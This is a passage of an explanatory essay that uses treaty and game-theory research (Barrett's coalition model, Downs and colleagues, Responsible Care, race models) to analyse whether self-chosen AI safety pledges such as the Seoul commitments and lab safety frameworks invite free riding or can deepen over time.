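# À la carte commitments and free riding in voluntary AI safety pledges

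## What it means to choose one's own obligations

Many treaties, and nearly all of AI companies' safety promises, give each party some choice over its obligations. An arrangement is à la carte when a party can accept some obligations, decline others, and still be a member. In a package, a party must accept every obligation or stay out. Governments have used both designs for decades, sometimes for the same rules.

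World trade agreements have been both optional and compulsory. In 1979 the Tokyo Round, a set of negotiations under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), produced several agreements on trade barriers other than tariffs. Joining them was optional, and only a fairly small group of mostly industrialised countries did. The next round, which ended in 1994, created the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose members had to accept everything the round had produced "without exception", in the words of the WTO's *A Summary of the Final Act of the Uruguay Round*. Several of the old optional agreements became obligations for every member and only four stayed optional, according to the WTO's *The GATT years*.

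Even under this package, each country listed its tariff cuts in its own national schedule, so members had the same kinds of obligations but at levels they had negotiated one by one.

### Three freedoms

"Voluntary" can refer to any of three separate choices: whether to join, which obligations to accept and how much to promise. Five arrangements, three between states and two for companies, combine these choices differently.

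| Arrangement | Free to stay out? | Free to decline some obligations? | Free to set the level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional weapons convention (1980), with a separate protocol for each kind of weapon | Yes | Yes, after accepting two protocols | Little; each protocol has one text |
| Labour conventions, for example No. 102 on social security (1952) | Yes, convention by convention | Yes, where the convention allows it | Only through listed exceptions |
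| Paris Agreement on climate change (2015) | Yes | No | Yes; each state writes its own climate pledge |
| Seoul commitments of AI companies (2024) | Yes | No; one text for all | Largely; each company sets its own risk thresholds |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) | Yes, though the law behind it still applies | Yes, by chapter | Little; independent experts wrote it |

The United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (1980) comes closest to a pure menu. A joining state must accept any two or more of the protocols, and it may add others at any time. It may also leave a single protocol on a year's notice, but if it is at war when the year ends, its withdrawal takes effect later.

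Members of the International Labour Organization (ILO) ratify its conventions one at a time. The ILO (2019), in its handbook of procedures, rules out any reservation that a convention does not provide for, but some conventions give states considerable choice. Convention 102 has nine parts, one for each kind of benefit, and a state need accept only three, including at least one from a shorter list of five. Angola ratified it in June 2025, accepting four parts (medical care, old age, work injury and maternity) and claiming two temporary exceptions, according to the treaty database entry for the Dutch government's *Convention concerning minimum standards of social security*. Suriname had accepted all nine parts seven months earlier, and both states count as parties to the convention.

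The Paris Agreement allows no reservations, so a member cannot decline the duty to submit a climate pledge, but each government decides what its pledge contains. In a self-set pledge like this, the party making the promise chooses its content or level. Governments set their pledges, report on them, undergo review and then pledge again, a cycle known as pledge and review.

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments agreed to the same text, but each sets its own limits on risk. Sixteen companies signed in May 2024, including several frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, praised the signatories for "all agreeing to the same commitments on AI safety" in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Under the text, archived as AGORA's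 *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company publishes its own safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Each also sets the thresholds above which it would consider a risk intolerable. The most demanding promise is not to develop or deploy a model at all if precautions cannot keep the risk below those thresholds, so its strictness depends on the thresholds a company picks. Companies should take advice on the thresholds from "trusted actors", including governments, and explain how they chose them, and they must give public reasons when they change their approach.

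The EU code differs from all of these because it is backed by a statute. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 signatories and then, separately, Elon Musk's xAI, which signed only one of the three chapters, on safety and security. xAI must still show in some other way that it meets the transparency and copyright requirements of the EU's AI Act, and the Commission's *General FAQ* makes clear that a company that signs nothing is in the same position. The company chooses only how to prove that it complies, which is a much smaller freedom than the one Angola used.

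### Who pays for safety and who benefits

The standing worry about these freedoms is free riding, which means enjoying a benefit that others provide while contributing less than one's share. Suppose a lab delays a release for six months while it works out how to test whether a model could help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen, and then publishes the method. People everywhere are a little safer, including competitors that skipped the work and their customers, but the lab alone pays the salaries and loses the six months. A government that pays for careful testing at home is in much the same position relative to other governments.

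The damage also often falls on people outside the agreement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of non-consensual intimate imagery, where the victims bear the harm, and notes that firms have less reason to prevent harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

Competition makes both problems worse, since a rival that skips safety work may also gain ground. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, an essay from the Paris AI summit of early 2025, describes a prisoner's dilemma in which every company would be better off if all of them moved carefully, but one that cuts corners while the others do not can move faster, spend less and take market share. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some behavioural evidence for this. Participants responded to their opponent's last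 move, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. They were playing a stylised game, so the result supports the mechanism but does not show how strong it is inside a company.

The free-riding account fits AI poorly in one important respect, because much safety work also protects the developer that does it. A developer loses business if its model leaks customers' data or gives reckless advice. The Seoul text includes promises that protect the developer as well as promises that mostly help other people, such as sharing information about risks. Guarding unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, protects a company's most valuable property (and the public too, if a thief would have misused them). If free riding is the main force, one would expect companies to neglect information sharing but guard their weights with or without a pledge.

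Theoretical results on competition are also mixed. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a supply chain in which one company supplies a language model to several competing firms that build products with it. The competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profits. The supplier may invest too little, because it does not capture the full value its safety work creates downstream. Frontier labs are suppliers of this kind, so the free-riding worry is most plausible for the companies the Seoul commitments cover. But Tsoy's supply chain has only one supplier, so it leaves out any race between labs.

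*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise warns against assuming that competition always reduces safety, and names liability as one factor that can change the outcome. Wildeford explains how liability might affect voluntary promises. When courts decide whether a company was negligent, they often look at what similar companies do. Once most labs have adopted a practice, a lab that skips it may struggle to defend itself in a lawsuit, so free riding becomes more expensive as more labs keep their word. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) is less hopeful. It grants that there may be some profit in safe AI but expects fierce competition to distort the calculation.

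### Depth, and why compliance rates mislead

Whether a promise changes anything depends on its baseline, which is what the party would have done without it. If a lab already tests every major model before release and would have continued without a promise, those tests are its baseline. Depth is how far an obligation requires a party to go beyond its baseline. The same lab's promise to hold each release until outside testers have finished has depth if the lab would not otherwise have waited. Breadth is how many of the parties that matter have accepted the obligation. The United Nations lists 128 parties to the conventional weapons convention, but its breadth also depends on whether they include the heavily armed states.

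The remaining terms describe what happens to promises across a group or over time. In a selection effect, parties accept mainly the obligations they already meet, as when governments ratify a convention on maternity pay only after their parliaments have passed the same rule. In a race to the bottom, each party weakens its standards because its rivals have weaker ones. For example, one lab cuts its testing from three months to one, and the next follows for fear of losing customers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that all the companies end up investing less in safety than they would like, while their places in the race stay about the same. In a ratchet, commitments rise step by step and seldom fall back. ILO procedure tends to have this effect, because a state must claim any optional exception when it ratifies a convention or lose it for good, but can give the exception up at any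 later date.

A high rate of compliance with a pledge may mean only that the parties chose obligations they could easily keep. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) made this argument about treaties. They were responding to lawyers and political scientists who had found that states mostly comply with their treaties, with hardly any enforcement, and who concluded that enforcement did not matter much. Downs and colleagues accepted the finding but rejected the conclusion. They imagined a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has hurt the district's orchestras. She counts the wrong notes at concerts, finds as few as in a neighbouring district that made no cuts, and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. She has overlooked that orchestras choose their own programmes and play easier pieces when they have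 less time to practise.

States choose which treaties to join, and AI companies have even more freedom in choosing their pledges. Suppose two labs each run ten safety tests on a new model. The first pledges to run ten and does so, while the second pledges to run thirty and runs twenty-four. The first lab has a perfect compliance rate and the second has broken its pledge, even though the second added fourteen tests and the first added none.

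Something similar applies to the Seoul promise to publish a safety framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published one by December 2025, including ten of the sixteen that signed at Seoul. Ten out of sixteen is a poor measure of what the pledge achieved, because several companies had begun publishing such policies in September 2023, eight months before they promised to, and because a thin framework counts the same as a demanding one.

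None of this proves that a well-kept promise is empty. Downs and colleagues conceded that even if compliance figures might mislead, it does not follow that enforcement matters. Going further requires estimating the baseline, or what states would have done without the agreement. They offered two rough estimates, the situation on the day of signing and the trend in the years before. Both can be wrong. The cuts in the arms treaties from the end of the Cold War look deep compared with earlier Soviet behaviour, but the political system behind that behaviour had since disappeared.

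For AI, the more likely error may instead be to underestimate how much a pledge demands. If competition is wearing standards down, a promise merely to maintain today's level of testing looks shallow when a lab makes it, but could constrain the lab considerably two years later, when it would otherwise have tested less. Such a pledge is worth reassessing after a rival has pulled ahead.

### The question and three answers

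Opinions differ on whether letting parties choose their own obligations produces only weak promises or allows commitments to grow over time. Some argue that parties choose the obligations that are easiest to meet, so an à la carte arrangement attracts many signatories but changes little. Others reply that an easy first promise brings in parties that would have refused a fixed package, and that experience, scrutiny and habit then lead them to promise more. A third view is that free choice can work, but only if it is combined with conditional commitments and a small set of obligations that no member may decline. A conditional commitment binds a party only if named others make or keep a comparable one.

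## The case that free choice selects weak obligations

Some people expect free choice to produce weak promises, even from honest governments and companies. A deep obligation is burdensome and mostly benefits others, so a party that can choose will pick a shallow one and honour it. On this view, parties accept deep obligations only when there is a penalty for breaking their word or for staying out, and voluntary arrangements usually have neither.

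### Deep treaties and the threat behind them

Downs and colleagues criticised what they called the "managerial" school. Abram Chayes, Antonia Chayes and others in this group held that states break treaties mainly because the wording is unclear, they lack the capacity to comply or circumstances change. If so, clearer rules and technical help should work better than punishment.

Downs and colleagues answered with a model of two countries that each charge tariffs of 100 percent and agree to cut them by the same amount. Both gain from the treaty, but each would gain more by keeping its own tariff high while the other cuts. As the agreed cut gets deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, and only the prospect of retaliation deters cheating. In their example, a 5 percent cut holds if a violation brings two periods of retaliation. Deeper cuts need longer retaliation,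 and even permanent retaliation can sustain a cut of only about 37 percent.

The model therefore predicts shallow treaties, rather than broken ones, where enforcement is weak. Several real agreements look shallow. SALT II, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, allowed the two sides' weapons to increase by 50 to 70 percent, roughly what they were already planning. Most of the reductions in ozone-depleting emissions associated with the Montreal Protocol came before governments ratified it.

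Downs and colleagues also found that where rules had become stricter over time, enforcement had grown too. Governments used formal sanctions only once under the GATT, but under the WTO, retaliation goes ahead unless the members unanimously reject it. Between 1954 and 1978, oil tankers discharged three to thirty times as much oil at sea as the rules allowed. Compliance became almost perfect after governments required separate ballast tanks and let ports detain ships without the right certificate, which cost the owner about $20,000 a day.

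Both cases are consistent with the claim that deep commitments need enforcement, but neither isolates the effect of punishment. The tanker rule also became easier to check, because an inspector can see a ballast tank in port much more easily than a discharge in mid-ocean. The trade round that strengthened enforcement also turned most of the optional agreements into a package, and governments that already wanted open markets may have been readier to accept both changes.

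Downs and colleagues also suggested deepening agreements by admitting only states that will seldom need to break the rules and letting them set a higher standard among themselves. They did not know whether states have to choose between a deep agreement and a broad one.

### Six parties and a common good

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) studied that choice for agreements that no outside authority can enforce. Such an agreement is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization published one of Barrett's worked examples, which has ten countries. Six parties, which could be frontier labs, are enough to show how it works.

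Each party chooses an effort, q. All six benefit from the total effort, Q, but each pays only for its own, and every extra bit of effort costs more than the last. A party's payoff is

Q − q²/2.

Suppose first that each party sets its own pledge. An extra unit of effort is worth 1 to the party that makes it, and the cost of a little more effort equals the effort already made, so each party stops at 1. Total effort is 6, and each party gets 6 minus its own cost of 0.5, or 5.5. All six would keep their pledges, but the pledges would have no depth, because each party would have made that effort anyway.

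If the six parties chose their effort jointly, they would count an extra unit's benefit to all six, which is 6, so each would raise its effort to 6. Total effort would be 36, and each party would get 36 − 18 = 18, more than three times what it gets when each decides alone.

If some parties form a coalition while the others stay out, the members choose the effort that is best for them as a group. Two members do 2 each, three do 3 each, and so on. Outsiders still do 1.

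| Members | Effort per member | Total effort | Payoff to a member | Payoff to an outsider | Payoff to a member that leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 6 | – | 5.5 | – |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 12 | 7.5 | 11.5 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 18 | 10 | 17.5 | 11.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 26 | 13.5 | 25.5 | 17.5 |
| 6 | 6 | 36 | 18 | – | 25.5 |

If one member leaves a coalition of four, it cuts its own effort from 4 to 1, and the remaining three each cut theirs from 4 to 3. Total effort falls by 6, so the leaver loses 6 in benefits. But its costs fall by 7.5, from 8 to 0.5, leaving it 1.5 better off. Members of a coalition of five or six would gain even more by leaving.

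In a coalition of three, a member that left would lose 4 in benefits and save 4 in costs, so it has no reason to go. An outsider gets 11.5 and would get only 10 as the fourth member, so it has no reason to join. Three is therefore the largest stable coalition. (A coalition of two is also stable in a weak sense, because a third party gains nothing by joining. FAO's example assumes that a party joins when it is indifferent.)

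The coalition doubles total effort from 6 to 12, and the six parties together get 57 instead of 33, with the largest gains going to those that did nothing extra. Full cooperation would give the six parties 108.

With these payoffs, the limit of three does not depend on the number of parties. If there were a hundred, three would still join, raising total effort from 100 to 106, whereas full cooperation would raise it to 10,000. FAO reports that with other cost and benefit curves, a stable coalition can include anywhere from no countries to all of them. But when many countries are involved, large coalitions form only where cooperation adds little. Barrett concluded that agreements of this kind can do little good when many countries share the resource.

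A package that parties can freely decline does even worse here. Suppose the agreement fixed effort at 6 for every member, however many joined. A party that joined would add 5 to the total, but its costs would rise by 17.5, so nobody would join. Barrett's coalition survives because its members do less when someone leaves, which mildly penalizes leaving. Removing the menu without also changing what happens to parties that stay out would not produce deep commitments.

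Barrett (2008) later drew a similar lesson for climate policy. He argued in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that a climate treaty must enforce participation as well as compliance. Trade restrictions might do this, but he warned that restrictions strong enough to matter may lack credibility and legitimacy.

### Who joins an industry club

Some of the best evidence on company pledges comes from the American chemical industry. Its main trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, launched the Responsible Care programme in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Every member had to adopt it, so the choice to join was all or nothing. The codes set out more than 100 management practices but left the targets to each company, much as the Seoul text leaves risk thresholds to each lab. A company that promised "ongoing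 reduction" of waste could in principle have satisfied the code by using less office paper. Companies assessed their own progress. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and it expelled nobody for falling short.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme could work without penalties. King and Lenox used data on 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. American law already required plants to report their toxic emissions to the government, so they could compare members with non-members without relying on what the programme published about itself. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit in a given year. They then scored each plant by the difference between that estimate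 and its reported emissions.

Larger and better-known firms were more likely to be members, but so were firms that polluted more than others in their line of business. This is the reverse of the selection effect in treaties. Economists call it adverse selection, and it arises when membership brings benefits and outsiders cannot tell membership apart from good conduct. A polluting company has more to gain from a good name and can point to the programme if someone sues it for negligence, so it joins and free rides as a member.

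King and Lenox found no sign that membership made firms cut emissions faster. In their main analysis, members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was not statistically significant when they compared each firm only with itself over time, a method that relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period. The evidence that membership brought no benefit is therefore stronger than the evidence that it did harm. Toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade, so the programme might have looked like a great success to anyone who saw only the total.

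The comparison has weaknesses. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms, which would make them look dirtier. Responsible Care also covered matters that emissions data do not measure. Nash, in *Industry Codes of Practice*, describes a study of 16 companies, all of which had begun to demand much more of their distributors.

Michael Lenox and Jennifer Nash then asked whether the threat of expulsion changes who joins. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) summarises their comparison of four trade association programmes, which covered more than 4,000 American firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. More polluting firms tended to join at least one of the programmes, while cleaner firms were more likely to join another. The programmes that avoided attracting polluters had a history of expelling members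 that broke the rules. A company that wants only the reputation that comes with membership has little reason to join if it expects to be publicly expelled.

Lenox presents this explanation as speculation, and four programmes are too few to test it. Causation could also run the other way, since a club of clean firms gives up little by agreeing to strict rules. Nash's history of the chemical distributors' association suggests that some clubs become strict for commercial reasons. The association ended the memberships of three companies in 1995 for refusing to take part in its checks, and later those of nine more that refused on-site audits. The manufacturers that supplied the distributors were already demanding audits, and a single credible audit was less trouble than many.

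The six-party model also shows the limit of expulsion, which can remove a laggard from the association but leaves it to carry on outside, where it may do no better. American competition law stops companies from jointly punishing rivals that never joined, so expulsion is about the strongest sanction a trade association has. Such sanctions make members more likely to keep a pledge, but they don't bring more companies into it.

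Responsible Care eventually changed. By 2002, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry had replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credited the research with a direct role in improving the programme. People who expect commitments to grow can fairly cite this episode, since a weak promise gave critics a standard for judging companies. But the critics also had independent data on every large plant, which few voluntary pledges provide.

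### When competition pushes standards down

Free riding alone does not make a party do less than it would have done with no agreement. In the six-party model, an outsider always does 1, however little the others do, because its own effort is still worth 1 to it. Standards fall only if a rival's carelessness makes it harder for everyone else to take care.

A race can have this effect. *Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2013) models a race in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI system and precautions slow a team down. Suppose there are only two teams and safety runs from 0 to 1, where 0.7 means a 70 percent chance that the winner's system causes no disaster. Each unit of safety reduces a team's speed by one unit. The leading team has a speed advantage of 0.3, and both teams know it.

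If each team thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster, the team behind will give up any amount of safety to win. The leader must then keep its safety level down to 0.3, because at any higher level the other team could overtake it by dropping its own precautions. The leader wins, with a 70 percent chance of disaster. If it had promised 0.8 and kept its word, the other team could have won with a safety level just below 0.5.

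The result is less grim if the teams mind losing less. Suppose each team values a safe win by the other team half as much as its own. The leader can then keep its safety level at 0.6, because the second team would have to cut its safety to just under 0.3 to overtake, which would leave it slightly worse off than letting the leader win. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman use "enmity" to mean how much a team dislikes losing to another. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* cites their finding that enmity can make a disaster more likely, and argues that working together on safety can reduce hostility between labs. It also quotes a promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI first. If OpenAI kept that promise, its enmity towards such a rival would be close to zero.

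In this model, a lab with a lead of 0.8 gives up nothing by promising that much safety, but if its lead shrinks to 0.3, it could lose the race by keeping the promise. That is when a pledge without a penalty is most likely to fail. But the model makes the severe assumptions that one winner takes everything and that the race happens only once. A lab that can sell a good product from second place has much less reason to gamble on safety.

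### Identical parties, one round, no private gain

Barrett's small coalition also depends on simplifying assumptions, and relaxing them changes the result by different amounts.

Real parties differ. If one of the six valued total effort four times as much as the others, it would do 4 without any agreement, and the total would rise from 6 to 9. Large chemical companies such as DuPont were in a similar position, because they had such a large share in the industry's reputation. One concerned party can therefore provide a good deal of safety, but a pledge to do 4 would still have no depth, because 4 would be that party's baseline. Differences also make it easier to see who would start an agreement, according to FAO, although more than one outcome may then be stable.

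Repetition matters more, at least in theory. Suppose the six parties cooperate fully and agree that if anyone cheats, all will permanently return to an effort of 1. A party that cheats gets 30.5 in the first round, because the other five still contribute an effort of 6 each, and 5.5 in every later round. A party that keeps its promise gets 18 every round, so cheating brings no net gain if the parties give each future round at least half the weight of the one before it.

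But carrying out the threat would hurt the five loyal parties. They would get 5.5 each by going back to an effort of 1, but 13.5 each by continuing without the cheat, so the cheat has good reason to expect them to continue. Barrett's second model therefore allows only punishments that the parties would not later agree to call off, and with many countries the result is again close to having no agreement. His pessimism is about large groups, however. A handful of frontier labs that watch one another closely and release new models every few months have better prospects than a hundred governments.

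The last assumption is that a party gains nothing from its own effort beyond its share of the common benefit. This is plainly wrong for labs, which have their own interest in guarding model weights. Suppose a party also receives a private gain of 2 from each unit of its effort. Every party then does 3 on its own instead of 1, which makes the world a good deal safer, but full cooperation now requires 8 instead of 6. The gap is still 5, and the largest stable coalition still has three members. In this model, private gain therefore raises the effort parties make without a promise but doesn't increase what promises achieve.

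All these calculations hold costs and preferences fixed. Downs and colleagues thought that changes in technology, prices and ideas had done more for international cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. If the cost of safety falls, or parties come to care more about it, they may accept obligations they would once have refused.

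## The case that free choice lets obligations grow

Defenders of free choice can accept that the first promises will be weak. They expect later ones to be stronger, because costs fall, parties learn and support grows once somebody has started. They also dispute that a broad agreement has to be shallow.

### One standard or many

Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, traced the supposed trade-off between breadth and depth to the assumption that every member must do the same thing. Suppose three countries pollute the same lake, but only two care much about cleaning it up. If a treaty sets one limit for all, the third country will sign only if the limit is loose. But it wants a loose limit only for itself and doesn't want the other two to pollute more. All three are better off if the treaty sets strict limits for the first two and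 a looser one for the third that is still below what it pollutes now.

Gilligan worked through an example with five countries. Without a treaty, four of them would each emit 1 unit of pollution and the fifth would emit 2. One country proposes a treaty with a separate limit for each member. If a member cheats, the others return to their old pollution levels for a time.

| | No treaty | Treaty without the fifth country | Treaty with all five |
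|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer | 1 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Each of the next three | 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Fifth country | 2 | 2 | 1.34 |
| Total pollution | 6 | 3.47 | 2.18 |

The fifth country cuts its pollution by only a third, but the others benefit so much that three of them accept far stricter limits in return. The proposer keeps a little of the gain by loosening its own limit.

Gilligan thought this explained why the GATT's founders invited many countries and admitted India, one of the world's most protectionist. Europe's monetary union, where all members had to share one money supply, did prompt arguments about leaving laggards behind.

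This example offers only limited support for self-set pledges, because its countries do not write their own limits and they punish cheating. The fifth country would also be better off outside the treaty, where it could pollute freely and still benefit from the others' cuts. It signs only because Gilligan assumed that no treaty takes effect until every invited country accepts, which he acknowledged as a limitation. If the others can go ahead without it, as the Seoul signatories could without any one lab, Barrett's free-riding problem returns. Gilligan therefore showed that unequal obligations can be deep, but not how much parties will promise when they choose their own.

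Later research also complicates the trade-off. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, call the idea too simple because depth has several dimensions, such as how specific the obligations are. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that large groups make shallower initial trade agreements because their members want different things, but expect this pattern to disappear in follow-up agreements.

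### Starting with the willing

In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), Downs and colleagues had instead argued that a large agreement is likely to end up deeper if it starts with a few committed states and admits the rest later. In their model, members vote on a single standard and need a two-thirds majority to change it.

An example with eleven countries shows how such a rule can protect an early standard. Each country's number, from 1 to 11, is the amount of pollution it wants the common limit to allow. The countries start from a high limit and tighten it one unit at a time. If all eleven join at the start, each change needs eight votes. Countries 1 to 8 will vote to move the limit from 9 to 8, but only seven want to go lower, so it stays at 8.

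If countries 1 to 5 start alone, they need four votes to change the limit and can lower it to 4. The other six can then join one at a time without loosening it, because even with all eleven as members, only seven want a looser limit, which is too few to change it.

But the later countries must join a club whose rule they dislike, so the advice is to admit each one only when it is willing to accept a strict limit. Until then, it may do nothing at all. Gilligan objected that this gives up the cuts these countries would have made under a looser limit of their own. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* presents a choice between narrow agreements that are deep and long-lasting and broad ones that are shallow and short-lived. In its model, a coalition that starts small can also become large over time, which is a more hopeful result than Barrett's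 limit of three.

A voluntary AI pledge has no voting rule of this kind. A lab that joins late writes its own safety framework, and earlier members cannot hold it to theirs. They can influence the new lab only by making a strict policy easier or more attractive to adopt.

### How early action changes later choices

Thomas Hale, who studies global public policy at Oxford, thinks this kind of influence can matter more than enforcement. In *Catalytic Cooperation* (2020), he identified three features of climate policy that the usual free-riding model leaves out. Countries that cut emissions often gain something for themselves, such as cleaner air. They differ in how much they want to act. And when some act, it becomes cheaper or more attractive for others to follow. Under these conditions, he argued, the main obstacle is that parties lack a reason to start.

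The effect on cost is the easiest to see. In *The Paris agreement survived the Trump administration. What happens now?* (2020), Hale cited California and Germany, whose early investments helped make renewable energy cheap enough to compete with fossil fuels in many uses. This is good evidence that early action can lower costs for everyone, but weaker evidence for the value of pledges, since both had invested heavily before the Paris Agreement existed.

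Early action can also create supporters at home. When Donald Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, he said he had been elected to represent Pittsburgh, not Paris. Pittsburgh's mayor promised to follow the Paris guidelines anyway, and many American states, cities and businesses also backed the agreement. Battistoni argues in *We Need Political, Not Technological, Innovation* that this kind of support matters more than new technology, and that governments should use existing technology in ways that build support for further action. But deeper commitments also provoke opponents. Hale expected fossil fuel industries, and the countries that depend on them, to fight harder as their survival came into question.

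When parties review one another's efforts, a government can learn which policies worked elsewhere and get help building the capacity to copy them, which makes its next pledge easier.

Norms may change as well. Hale (2018) described institutions that work by changing what parties want over time, without making their promises more binding. If most governments have announced a target, a government without one may have to explain why to its voters. This is hard to test, because a government that follows its neighbours out of embarrassment looks much like one that follows them because the technology has become cheaper.

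Charles Sabel and David Victor offer another reason to start with loose obligations: nobody yet knows what good ones would look like. In their essay *Can the world meet the challenge of climate change?* they recommend "experimentalist governance", in which people who know a problem in detail get incentives to try solutions. Everyone expects false starts, and the solutions that work become standards for all, with room for local needs. Sabel and Zeitlin describe the goals and methods as provisional, so that parties can fix problems from one round in the next. They report that such arrangements are common in the European Union, for instance in energy and telecommunications.

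Sabel and Victor support letting parties experiment freely, provided that somebody then turns the successful experiments into rules that apply to everyone. A system that only collects pledges leaves out that step.

### Six parties and a falling cost

In the six-party model, commitments grow if the cost of effort falls by a fifth each round. A party's cost for effort q is now c × q²/2, where c starts at 1 and falls to 0.8, 0.64 and 0.512. An extra unit of effort is still worth 1 to the party that makes it and costs c × q, so a party acting alone stops at 1/c. That extra unit is worth 6 to the whole group, so the joint optimum is 6/c.

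| Round | Effort each party chooses alone | Joint optimum | Payoff to each, acting alone | Payoff to each under full cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 5.5 | 18 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 7.5 | 6.9 | 22.5 |
| 3 | 1.56 | 9.4 | 8.6 | 28.1 |
| 4 | 1.95 | 11.7 | 10.7 | 35.2 |

Free riding stays as strong as ever even as the pledges ratchet up. Effort nearly doubles by the fourth round, and every party keeps its word without any threat of punishment. But the joint optimum stays six times higher than what the parties do, and each party's loss from the lack of cooperation grows from 12.5 to 24.4. The largest stable coalition still has three members, and the pledges have no depth in any round.

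Rising pledges are therefore compatible with both views. They make the world safer, but they do not show that the parties have overcome free riding, or even that the pledges had any effect.

Hale's argument goes further, because early action itself lowers the cost. Suppose the cost falls by a fifth only if total first-round effort reaches 7 instead of 6. One party could achieve this by doing 2 while the other five do 1 each. It would be 0.5 worse off in that round but about 1.4 better off in the next, so it would gain from going first if it gave the next round at least 37 percent as much weight as the present one. The other five would gain even more, because they would get the lower cost without the extra effort. Each of them would therefore prefer somebody else to start, but one willing party is enough to lower the cost.

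This also complicates the test of depth that Downs and colleagues proposed. In the second round all six parties pledge 1.25, and none goes beyond its baseline, but their baselines are higher because one party moved first. If a pledge prompted that first move, it changed what all six did, and comparing each party's later pledge with its baseline would not show the change.

### If-then commitments as prototypes

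In AI, Anthropic moved first, publishing a safety framework in September 2023. In a later version, it said it hoped the policy would "serve as a prototype for other companies". OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published their own frameworks.

*Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* says the policy probably spurred the OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks and the Seoul commitments. Copying may not fully explain them, since the British government promoted similar ideas around its AI summit in November 2023. The paper also criticises Anthropic for giving a misleading impression of how firmly the policy required it to pause.

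Holden Karnofsky, who had helped develop the idea behind these frameworks, set out the case for them in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. Under an if-then commitment, a lab whose model has a certain dangerous capability must have certain precautions in place, and will delay the model if they are not ready. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, the lab must make sure users cannot easily get such help from it and terrorists are very unlikely to be able to steal its weights. The "if" is about the lab's own model, whereas a conditional commitment depends on what other parties do.

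Such a promise was attractive partly because people could agree on it without agreeing about the future. Those who expected dangerous models soon would expect it to trigger serious precautions, while those who doubted the danger would expect it to require little more than testing. A lab could also use its promise to plan ahead. Anthropic reported that its security and other safety teams had to greatly increase hiring to have a reasonable chance of being ready in time. Karnofsky argued that if labs could release powerful models only with strong precautions, they might begin to compete on the quality of those precautions, in a "race to the top".

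Testing could also get cheaper. The most informative experiment would test whether novices could make a weapon with a model's help, but that is too dangerous. A safer but still expensive version would have them do similar laboratory work with a harmless substitute. Researchers could also let novices consult a human expert who stands in for a future model, then turn the questions that came up into an automated test. Once someone pays for the slow experiment, many labs could use the quick test. This is the closest parallel in AI to Germany's investment in renewable energy.

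Once a lab has published a promise, other people can hold the lab to it. Karnofsky noted that two companies' policies provided for telling the board or the wider staff about key decisions, which made it more likely that someone would notice a breach. A business customer could ask whether the lab had run the tests it promised, and a regulator could use the policy as a draft for a rule. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky explains that the promises did not need to be ironclad to make companies work urgently on precautions, because falling short would still be embarrassing. Wildeford adds that this pressure depends on governments and the public paying attention.

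Even in 2024, Karnofsky did not expect voluntary promises to be enough. He thought companies would still race towards large commercial opportunities and labs would eventually need outside auditors and regulation. On his example timeline, policymakers might be able to write rules based on tested practices in as little as about two years. In the meantime, a lab's promise could include an escape clause that released it if a rival without similar precautions was close to building a more capable model. Such a clause makes the promise easier to accept, but it also stops obligations from growing when competition is strongest.

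### Falling costs, visible progress and time

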